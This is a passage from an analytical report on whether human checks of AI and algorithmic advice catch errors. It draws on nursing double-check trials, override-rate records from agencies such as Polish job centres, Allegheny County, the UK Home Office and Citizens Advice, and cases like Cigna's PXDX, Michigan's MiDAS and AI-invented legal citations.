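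A randomized trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested properly independent checks. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals completed two-hour simulations that contained deliberate errors, and every pair tried both single checking and independent double checking.

| Errors detected | One nurse | Independent double check |
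|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five years' experience or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The double check helped, but less than it would have if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated. In that case, two nurses who each caught 66.3% of errors would together catch about 89%. The pairs achieved roughly half of that gain over a single nurse. Some errors are probably hard for everyone, so two nurses can miss the same ones even when they don't share answers. People also tried less hard when they knew that someone else would check. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

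The extra check added about five minutes per set of medicines. It did not improve the detection rate of less experienced nurses, which fell slightly, possibly by chance. A benefits office that assigned two new caseworkers to check each other's answers might also spend extra time without improving accuracy.

### What a second look can find

The kind of error matters as much as the number of checkers. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) had nurses care for a simulated patient. According to *Independent double checks*, by the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, single checks caught 54% of wrong vials and double checks caught all of them. Single checks caught only 9% of wrong doses, and double checks caught only 33%.

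A nurse can detect a wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but detecting a wrong dose requires noticing that the order itself doesn't suit the patient's weight. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) define a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources. By their definition, only the first task is a check, while the second requires critical thinking. The same distinction applies to citations. A caseworker can tell by comparison that a passage concerns the wrong tax credit, but must know the client and the rule to notice that a correct passage doesn't apply to a 45-year-old.

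Specific prompts can help people check. In a simulation by White and colleagues, which ECRI summarizes, a second nurse had to notice that a medicine was meant for another patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a checklist that didn't mention the patient's identity, and 80% with one that told them to verify it. By contrast, the general prompt "Verify" had no measurable effect on Skitka's students. For the medical deduction, a useful prompt would ask whether the person with the expense is at least 60 or has a disability.

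A checklist can't include every condition, and people can check a step and still miss an error in it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had already occurred when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but passed it as correct. The nurses were working in simulated emergencies, so these results probably overstate how often an ordinary check fails.

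### Why a citation check is usually primed

A caseworker who opens a citation is in much the same position as the nurse looking at the syringe. The caseworker has already read the answer, and the assistant chose the passage to go with it. The caseworker then naturally asks whether the passage fits the answer, but should be asking how the manual applies to this client.

An independent check would require someone to work from the question and the client's facts before seeing the assistant's answer. The caseworker could do this alone, or a colleague could receive the question without the answer. Either approach would use up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so an office could do this only for some questions. In nursing, Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring double checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

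As a compromise that takes less work, the assistant could show the whole manual section first, ask the caseworker to record which conditions the client meets, and only then reveal its answer. This combines a forcing step with specific prompts, and the caseworker still wouldn't have to find the section. No experiment has tested the combination, and the check would be only partly independent because the assistant would still choose the section.

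The nursing evidence is in some ways the best guide to a busy benefits office, because it shows what happened to a compulsory check after years of use by trained staff with other people waiting. One difference is that a junior nurse may hesitate to correct a senior colleague, while a caseworker can reject an AI's answer without embarrassing anyone. But people can hand responsibility to a machine too. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task tended to make more errors.

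Independent checks also can't make up for an incomplete source. If two caseworkers separately look up the Georgia driver's deduction in the federal regulation, both will probably arrive at $12.13. Neither would have found the state's flat deduction of $161, even though their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

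## Records from agencies that use AI advice

Most experiments last minutes or weeks, while some agencies have years of records from staff who use AI advice in their ordinary work. The override rate is the easiest figure to extract from these records. On its own, it can't show whether checking works, although agencies and their critics both cite it as evidence about human oversight.

### Three offices with the same override rate

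Suppose three offices each report that caseworkers changed 2% of an assistant's answers. The table shows what might have happened to 1,000 answers in each office.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the AI got wrong | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that staff corrected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Right answers that staff spoiled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
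| Wrong answers after checking | 0 | 180 | 40 |

A low override rate means that caseworkers seldom reject the AI's advice, but it doesn't show whether checking improves accuracy. It could come from an office with an excellent assistant and perfect checkers, an office with a poor assistant whose staff miss nine errors in ten, or an office where checking doubled the number of errors. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it could come from alert staff, a bad assistant, or people who distrust a good one.

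To tell these offices apart, a manager needs separate override rates for wrong answers and right ones. Somebody therefore has to establish which answers were wrong, which is the expensive part. The override rate on wrong answers also slightly overstates how often checkers correct errors, since a caseworker can replace one wrong answer with another.

If an agency knows its AI's error rate, a low override rate can prove that checking is failing. The UK government reviewed answers to 1,338 questions put to its public chatbot and found 90% accuracy, up from 76% in its earliest test, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). If caseworkers had an assistant that accurate and changed 2% of its answers, they would correct at most a fifth of its errors, and only if every change corrected an error. Proving that checking succeeds would take more evidence than these two rates.

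Agencies also differ in what they count as a change. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, uses AI to draft letters that confirm what an adviser told a client. Joseph (2026) reports in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that advisers sent more than 45% of the drafts unchanged and another 47% with minimal edits. A minimal edit might fix a comma or a repayment date. The adjudicators in the Colorado trial also edited most of their drafts, but the edited drafts were no better than the ones they wrote alone. To learn anything from its edits, an agency should at least record whether each one changed the substance of the advice.

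### Disagreement that leaves no record

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff interviewed each person at a computer. GISWatch explains that the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the total to assign a profile. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). People in the third had restricted access to job programmes.

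Staff could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to a 2015 study for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The people they profiled had no right to challenge the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

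Drawing on interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that the staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly. Some worked around it without formally correcting it. For instance, a clerk who disagreed with a profile might record an interview answer differently so that the algorithm produced another profile. The official statistics would count that case as agreement, so they can't establish that the staff simply approved whatever the algorithm produced.

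A caseworker who doubts a policy assistant's answer might reword the question until the assistant gives the expected one, and the log would then show an accepted answer. Agencies should therefore look for repeated questions about the same client, which may be unrecorded overrides.

Most earlier research on oversight concentrated on the limits of people's thinking. In *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish system, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue that the surrounding policy and organisation also affect how well staff supervise an algorithm. They discuss electronic surveillance as one of the policy factors. This matters for an agency that wants better records, because measuring overrides may discourage caseworkers from making them. If a caseworker has to explain every override to a manager but never has to explain an acceptance, accepting is the safer choice. Asking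 caseworkers to explain a random selection of both overrides and acceptances would remove some of that pressure.

Spanish police records don't show every case in which an officer disagreed with the software's advice. Police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that affects how much protection she receives. The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's level about 95% of the time. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases in which they thought it was too high.

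It is also hard to tell which of VioGén's risk levels were wrong. If the police protect a woman rated high risk and nothing happens, the software may have overestimated the danger or the protection may have worked. Benefits agencies can identify wrong answers more easily. If an assistant says whether Georgia counts mileage in a borrowed car, an expert can check the rule months later, and whatever the agency did in response won't have changed it.

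### A fault that separated right scores from wrong ones

The most informative record comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether the county should investigate the family. A tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. This allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare those scores with the ones the tool should have shown.

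Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. An override rate for the whole period could not have shown this. The comparison was possible because the fault had affected only some of the scores and the county had kept enough data to recalculate them.

This result is more encouraging than the California trial, in which wrong suggestions misled about half of the caseworkers who would otherwise have been right. The call staff had heard the caller's allegation and could look at records about the family, while the California caseworkers had only their memory to rely on. Although the call staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, they may not have caught most of them. "Wrong" here means that a score differed from the tool's correct calculation, and even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to what will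 happen to a child.

A benefits agency could copy this method whenever it discovers a fault. Suppose an assistant kept quoting the old rule on internet fees for six weeks after Congress abolished it. The agency would know that every answer allowing those fees was wrong, and it could count how many eligibility workers included the fees in a client's shelter costs. This analysis would take little work, but only if the agency had stored each answer, the version of the source behind it, and the worker's decision.

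### The Home Office pilots

The UK Home Office has tested two AI tools with officials who decide asylum claims, a job much closer to an eligibility worker's than to a helper's. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises official notes about conditions in an applicant's country, so it resembles a benefits policy assistant. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials with and without each tool.

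| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Reviewers also examined a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion whether or not the official had used a tool. In the summary pilot, they rejected no decisions for reasons related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tools had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

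For the summaries, this conclusion provides almost no evidence about checking, because technical specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary, so even a careless official would have had few errors to miss. The Home Office was right to keep faulty summaries out of live asylum claims, but it could have given them to officials in a training exercise on closed cases and counted how many faults they found.

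The officials would have had a hard time finding them because the designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. Some users said the missing references reduced the time they saved, presumably because they had to search the transcript for whatever they wanted to confirm. Only 42% of those surveyed thought the summary gave the right amount of information.

The survey evidence is also weaker than it looks. The often-quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries appears to come from 26 responses, which would make it six people. In interviews, nobody thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is also weak evidence because people can't easily report an influence they didn't notice.

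Users of the policy search tool said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of those surveyed were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately. The Home Office did not report how often the tool was wrong, so readers cannot tell whether users trusted it too much or too little.

The policy search tool has been in regular use since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials don't have to verify the output against the original material, and they want the government to suspend both tools. The government answers that officials must read all the evidence in a case before deciding it. The search tool's design also requires them to open the full policy note. The objection and the answer can both be true, because an official can read a whole transcript without comparing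 it with the summary, and can open a policy note without looking for what the tool left out.

Summaries saved officials 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, so a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. A good summary may make a long transcript easier to follow, or officials may read less of the transcript when they have a summary. A log of which pages they opened would help to distinguish the two explanations.

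When a member of Parliament requested the tools' error rates in April 2026, the minister, Norris, repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Eight days later, in an answer about monitoring, he listed expert testing of the search tool, an inbox for reporting errors and the department's ordinary quality checks, and said a similar approach was being set out for the summaries. He did not mention specialists reading every summary before officials saw it. If they no longer do, and the tool is no better than it was in 2024, about one in eleven summaries that officials now receive contains a fault. The inbox will collect the faults that officials notice, but calculating a detection rate also requires counting the ones they miss.

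### Supervisors who approve each answer

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, has a stricter checking requirement than most organisations. Its AI assistant, Caddy, supports advisers who help people with benefits, debt and housing. Caddy searches GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reviews the draft, adds any corrections, and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. The adviser sees only what the supervisor has approved.

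SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes a session at which an audience member suggested that this step was unnecessary and that the money might be better spent on training. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the step a crucial safeguard against AI errors. The published results can't settle the disagreement, although they seem to at first.

The best-known result is that 80% of Caddy's drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision. It comes from *Caddy*, a page from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government team that helped develop the assistant. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports the same 80% as the share of drafts that supervisors approved, and treats it as the share of correct answers. These are three different quantities, because a supervisor can approve a draft after editing it, or approve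 one that is wrong.

Supervisors therefore revised or rejected about 20% of the drafts, but nobody has published how many they rejected. If the 80% refers to drafts that needed no revision, the rejection rate could be from zero to about 20%.

Supervisors could change 20% of drafts whether Caddy made many errors or few. If they correct 60% of wrong drafts and change 2% of right ones, as in the earlier worked example, Caddy's error rate would be about 31%, and roughly 15% of the drafts they passed unchanged would be wrong. If they were more suspicious, correcting 90% of wrong drafts and needlessly changing 15% of right ones, the error rate would be about 7%, and fewer than 1% of the unchanged drafts would be wrong.

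Citizens Advice and i.AI ran a randomised trial of Caddy, a customer service AI assistant, covering six local offices and more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used it. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The time to get an answer fell from ten minutes to four.

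These results are useful for a charity with too few supervisors, but they rely on what advisers reported, and confidence is a poor measure of accuracy. The trial also could not measure the effect of the check, because supervisors reviewed every draft and no group received Caddy's answers unchecked. A second randomization, with experts grading both the drafts and the answers that supervisors released, would have measured both the detection rate and the false override rate.

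*Building better frontline services*, an i.AI page archived in September 2026, reports that Caddy is in more than 40 local offices, with over 70 more on a waiting list, and that it sends answers for human checks "when needed". Some advisers had wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor. Selective checking could use supervisors' time well if the charity knows which answers are likely to be wrong. To find out, it would need to have answers graded, including a sample of those that nobody checked.

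Citizens Advice also hopes to build a bank of fully accurate answers that advisers could use without review. Stanford Law School describes this as a possible route to a chatbot for the public. If answers enter the bank once a supervisor approves them, any error the supervisor misses will enter too, and advisers will repeat it to multiple clients. Each answer would need a blind review by a second expert and an expiry date tied to the rule it states.

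### Michigan's flags

Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), reviews SNAP cases instead of answering policy questions. It flags likely errors and inconsistencies before the state approves a case, and an eligibility specialist decides what to do about each one. The state told Michigan Advance that MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI platform (*Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026).

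In March 2026 David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months. He also said it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake and others have reported the two figures together, which suggests that the money came from all 17,500 reviews. But Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* links the $150,000 to about 1,500 case reads. If that is correct, the tool found about $100 in potential errors per case, compared with less than $9 if the figure covers every review.

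Neither amount measures savings. A potential error is only a flag, and Michigan has not disclosed how often the flags are mistaken, as some are. For example, the tool might flag a pay stub that doesn't match the client's stated wages, and the specialist might lower the benefit. The reduction may correct an overpayment, or it may be a mistake because the pay stub included a single week of overtime. The total would include it in either case.

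Nevada's figures have the same limitation. SAS, which supplies the state's software, reported that the software helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says the software has not led to wrongful denials or delays. That is reassuring if the state checked for them, but in a system that searches for overpayments, a wrongful denial may be discovered only if the client appeals.

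The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan, wary after an earlier state system had wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, filed a records request in July. The request, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), covers the procedures for reviewing flags, any records of false or fabricated outputs, any audit logs, and whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its conclusion. The last item matters most for a check, because a specialist who sees "income discrepancy" and the two conflicting documents can judge the flag, while one who sees only a high risk score has to repeat the whole review or accept the score.

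It is possible to publish a false-alarm rate, as i.AI did in a research project called Medguard. The project tested an AI system that looked for dangerous prescriptions in real patient records, and experts reviewed 277 cases. The system found every known problem but raised false alarms for 17% of patients. It both identified all the relevant problems and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. Most of its failures came from reasoning badly about the individual patient. Anyone deciding whether to use such a system can use these figures to estimate how much work its flags would create and how often a reviewer would need to overrule its recommended action.

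Michigan could get similar figures without much new work. State auditors already reinvestigate a random sample of SNAP cases. For each sampled case the tool had read, the state could record whether the tool flagged any error the auditors found and whether a specialist dismissed the flag. The sample covers only paid cases, so it would miss people the state wrongly turned away. But states review denials separately, and Michigan could match those reviews to the tool's records too.

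### What logs can and can't settle

An agency with a policy assistant could start by logging which sources caseworkers open. A click doesn't prove that anyone read the page, but if caseworkers open only 10% of the cited sources and have no other copy of the manual, they can't be fully checking the citations in more than 10% of the answers. Even if those checks were as good as in the earlier worked example, an assistant with a 15% error rate would still leave 14.3% of the final answers wrong. The log could also record how long each source stays open, since closing a manual section with three charts after four seconds is nearly as strong a sign that the caseworker didn't check it as never opening it.

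The log should also keep the answer as the caseworker saw it, the date of the source, the relevant facts about the client and the final decision. These details would let the agency review old answers when it discovers a fault, as the researchers did in Allegheny County. Click counts would show whether staff comply with the requirement to check citations.

Comparing the accuracy of answers that staff checked with those they didn't can mislead. If caseworkers open the source mainly for hard questions, checked answers may be wrong more often than unchecked ones even when checking helps. The agency could avoid this problem by requiring checks on a random half of answers for a month, a trial that nobody has yet run.

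### Reviewing answers blind

An agency can't tell from a log which answers were wrong. An experienced reviewer has to work out the right answer from the question and the client's facts, without seeing the assistant's or the caseworker's conclusion, which could bias the review.

Finding the assistant's errors takes a lot of work because most answers are right. If the assistant errs 5% of the time, a reviewer has to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors. That takes 250 hours at 7.5 minutes per answer, which is probably too little time for a hard question.

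An agency can save much of this time by reviewing every answer that caseworkers changed but only a sample of those they accepted. Suppose caseworkers changed 40 of 2,000 answers. The reviewer checks all 40 and finds that 30 changes corrected an error and 10 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The reviewer then checks 400 of the 1,960 accepted answers and finds 16 wrong, or 4%, which implies about 78 wrong answers among all 1,960. The assistant therefore made about 108 errors, and caseworkers corrected 30 of them, a detection rate of 28%. They also replaced about 0.5% of the assistant's right answers with wrong ones.

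This took 440 reviews instead of 2,000, but the estimate is less precise. With only 16 errors in the sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 42%. Even 42% would be bad news for an office that had assumed its staff caught most errors.

### Seeded errors

Airport security uses a faster method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener responds. The screener then learns that the weapon was not there. The airport doesn't have to wait for a passenger to bring a gun, and it knows how many weapons the screeners should have found.

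Seeded errors would work the same way in a benefits office. If caseworkers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the true detection rate is probably between about 50% and 70% (the 95% confidence interval). The table compares the work needed to collect 100 errors by each method, at 7.5 minutes per answer.

| Source of the 100 errors | Answers to examine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 100 | 12.5 hours |
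| The AI's own errors, if 5% of answers are wrong | 2,000 | 250 hours |
| The AI's own errors, if 1% of answers are wrong | 10,000 | 1,250 hours |

The advantage of seeding grows as the assistant improves. The margin of 10 points assumes that each result is independent. If a few people see most of the seeded errors, and some of them are much more careful than others, the margin could easily be 14 points or more. Fifty caseworkers who see two each would give a better estimate for the office than five who see 20 each. But two results are too few to judge an individual, so managers shouldn't use them in performance reviews.

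An office also has to measure false overrides, where staff reject a correct answer, because staff could get a perfect score on a test made up only of errors by rejecting everything. This takes more answers because the rate is lower. To estimate a false override rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, an office would need about 750 answers that it knows to be correct, many of which can come from the blind review.

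The kinds of errors seeded affect the result more than their number does. As in a trial, they should include real quotations that leave out a condition or an exception, as well as invented sources. The most realistic errors to seed are the assistant's own past mistakes, which a blind review uncovers anyway. An office should also report the results for each kind of error, although with only 20 seeded errors of one kind, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points.

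A seeded error must never reach a client. For eligibility workers, the software can reveal the test when the worker tries to save the decision, before it calculates any benefit. A helper on the phone may repeat a wrong answer aloud within seconds, so practice questions between calls are the only safe way to test helpers. Helpers will probably check those more carefully than they would with someone waiting, so the results will overstate how many errors they catch on real calls. A two-minute limit per question would make the test more realistic.

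Offices should repeat the test, partly because staff who rely on an assistant may gradually forget the rules. With 100 seeds a year, a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 40% would be clearly larger than chance variation, but an office would need about 400 seeds a year to distinguish a fall to 50% from chance.

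## Cases in which checking became a formality

Few organizations have measured how many errors their checkers catch, so most of what the public knows about failed checks comes from journalists, lawsuits and court records. The four cases below each show a different way a check can become a formality. None involves a caseworker checking a citation about benefits, and two involve systems that followed fixed rules instead of using a language model.

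### Denials signed in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a system called PXDX for some of these reviews. The system compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests that Cigna accepted for it, and company doctors signed the denials. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

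One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending two minutes on each file would have taken about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. A spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that PXDX speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Some of the former employees who described the process were anonymous, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials. HealthLeaders reported that two Cigna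 members alleged the same thing in a California lawsuit.

It is much less clear how many of the denials were wrong. Muney said the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. One patient, himself a physician, fought the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. But Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so appeals are weak evidence about the rest. There is strong evidence that the doctors' signatures meant little. If the doctors checked almost nothing, the error rate after their review was the software's error rate, which is unknown.

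The process also made financial sense for Cigna. The tests typically cost a few hundred dollars, and former executives said that processing a denial normally could cost about as much. A benefits office faces a similar problem when the staff time for a careful check costs more than a mistake would cost the office, even if the client would lose far more.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud. If an employer's wage report didn't match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by mail, was found by default to have committed intentional fraud. Patti Jo Cahoo, who says she never saw her questionnaire, received a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of four times that amount.

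The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Advance credits the state's auditor general with this review, but the agency's own releases indicate that the agency did it. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% applied to cases handled solely by computer. The figure therefore can't show how well people check.

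The agency's final results, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), separate the two groups.

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud.

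Human involvement may have prevented many false findings, but the table can't establish this because the agency did not refer cases to investigators at random. The table also leaves out any flags that investigators dismissed before the agency issued a finding, so it doesn't show how often investigators caught false flags. Even so, about 9,900 findings that went to an investigator were later reversed.

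Checking became a formality partly because staff often applied the same rules as the computer. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a federal district court in Michigan described decision charts, or "logic trees", that required a finding of fraud if someone did not answer. Staff who made the decision themselves used the same charts. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside every step but one in the relevant period. The agency still found her guilty of fraud, and she later won her appeal.

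In other files, it is hard to tell whether a person decided anything. An employee opened Kristen Mendyk's cases, but the later stages are marked "batch", which meant the step was automatic. Those stages took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still said that an examiner had made the findings.

A more careful check against agency policy would often have confirmed the error. Halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the agency explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. For example, someone might earn $1,300 a week for six weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the next seven. Averaging the $7,800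 over all 13 weeks makes it look as if the person earned $600 a week even while claiming benefits. An investigator who followed the policy would have found fraud, just as a caseworker who follows the federal regulation would give the Georgia driver $12.13.

Missing evidence probably contributed too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* cites records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggesting that MiDAS lacked some older data and could not read documents that people had faxed to the agency. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem with importing the data. Judges hearing appeals noticed missing records in spring 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped the automatic findings. Claimants brought their own copies to the judges, who could therefore see records that anyone working from the MiDAS screen could not.

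The court's description comes from a pretrial ruling that let the lawsuit continue. In 2023 an appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims against them. It did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

### Lawyers who have to check

Courts can punish lawyers who don't check their citations, but invented citations keep appearing in filings. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up.

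| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the October one from Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company. *Commit or Abstain?* reports 2,203 court matters, which is probably a slightly later count from the same database.

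Of the 1,492 US entries in October, 587 involved a lawyer. The 885 that involved people representing themselves are not evidence about lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October. An entry can record a warning instead of a punishment, and in a few cases nobody confirmed that the person had used AI.

The count can't show that the duty fails, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Suppose lawyers submitted 100,000 AI-assisted filings one year and 0.4% contained an invented citation. If they submitted 500,000 the next year and 0.2% did, the number of bad filings would rise from 400 to 1,000 even though the error rate had halved. Courts may also be getting better at spotting invented citations. The count includes only the filings they catch, as Social Science Space points out, so the true number could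 be much higher.

Measuring the effect of the duty would require not only an accurate error rate but also an estimate of how many invented citations lawyers would have filed without it. A study could compare courts that require a certificate of verification with similar courts that don't, by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each. This comparison may be possible. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule under which filings must include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited", while the federal Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill AI.

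The database does show that some lawyers don't check citations even when they are required to and can be penalized for not doing so. Liu and colleagues, who used court records while developing their test of citation-checking software, found that some lawyers blamed a lack of time. They also found that newer models put more citations in each document, so a filing takes longer to check even if each citation is more reliable.

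Some lawyers do only the easiest part of the check, even after someone has pointed out a mistake. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 employees, and had made this lawyer chair of its AI subcommittee. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the court objected to a similar correction, which deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. A caseworker could make the same mistake by replacing a broken link without reconsidering the answer.

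### A report with an organization's name on it

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The government had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at the same university. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme that had averaged people's income much as Michigan did.

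Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The false references are therefore not in dispute, but Deloitte did not say publicly whether AI had produced them or who had checked the draft. The government department said that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

Presumably, nobody at the firm or the department opened all the references before publication. When several people approve a document, each may assume that someone else has checked the details, as some nurses seem to do when they know a second nurse will check. A benefits agency has a similar problem if its staff trust an AI assistant because the vendor tested it, while the vendor relies on staff to catch mistakes. The agency would need to name the person responsible for opening the sources, because having two organizations'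 names on a document doesn't show that anyone opened them.

### Four routes to a rubber stamp

A quota can make checking impossible by leaving too little time for it. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. For other reviews, early 2022 dashboards listed four minutes for approving an expensive treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues complaining, "We can't do these cases in four minutes" (from a ProPublica article reposted by the doctors' group PNHP). In a benefits office, a caseworker who gets 60 AI answers a day and spends 7.5 minutes checking each would need seven and a half hours for checking alone. The office could require a check of every answer, and receive a signed record of each one, without having enough staff to do the checks.

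Last-minute work has the same effect as a quota. In a 2025 Delaware case, a lawyer received a filing from colleagues at the last minute, and the court later found invented legal authorities in it. The lawyer took responsibility, but the judge fined only the two colleagues, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Cigna's electronic signatures recorded who had approved a denial, but not whether that person had opened the file. With MiDAS, the Michigan court noted that human involvement could be established only if someone had edited the file, so the file couldn't distinguish an employee who read everything and agreed from one who read nothing. A box labeled "I have checked the source" doesn't solve this, because ticking it takes less time than checking. Asking caseworkers for a fact that appears only in the source, such as the condition a client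 must meet, makes it harder to skip the check.

CSG, a consultant to Michigan's agency, proposed that MiDAS recommend decisions for examiners to review. Examiners would need a manager's approval to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. The court did not say in its ruling that the agency adopted this rule. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, which would have given examiners a second reason to agree with MiDAS.

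Call staff in Allegheny County worked under a similar rule and were still less likely to follow risk scores that were wrong. But they had evidence of their own, while a caseworker with only a vague doubt about an AI answer has less evidence to take to a manager. Accepting the answer also takes no extra work.

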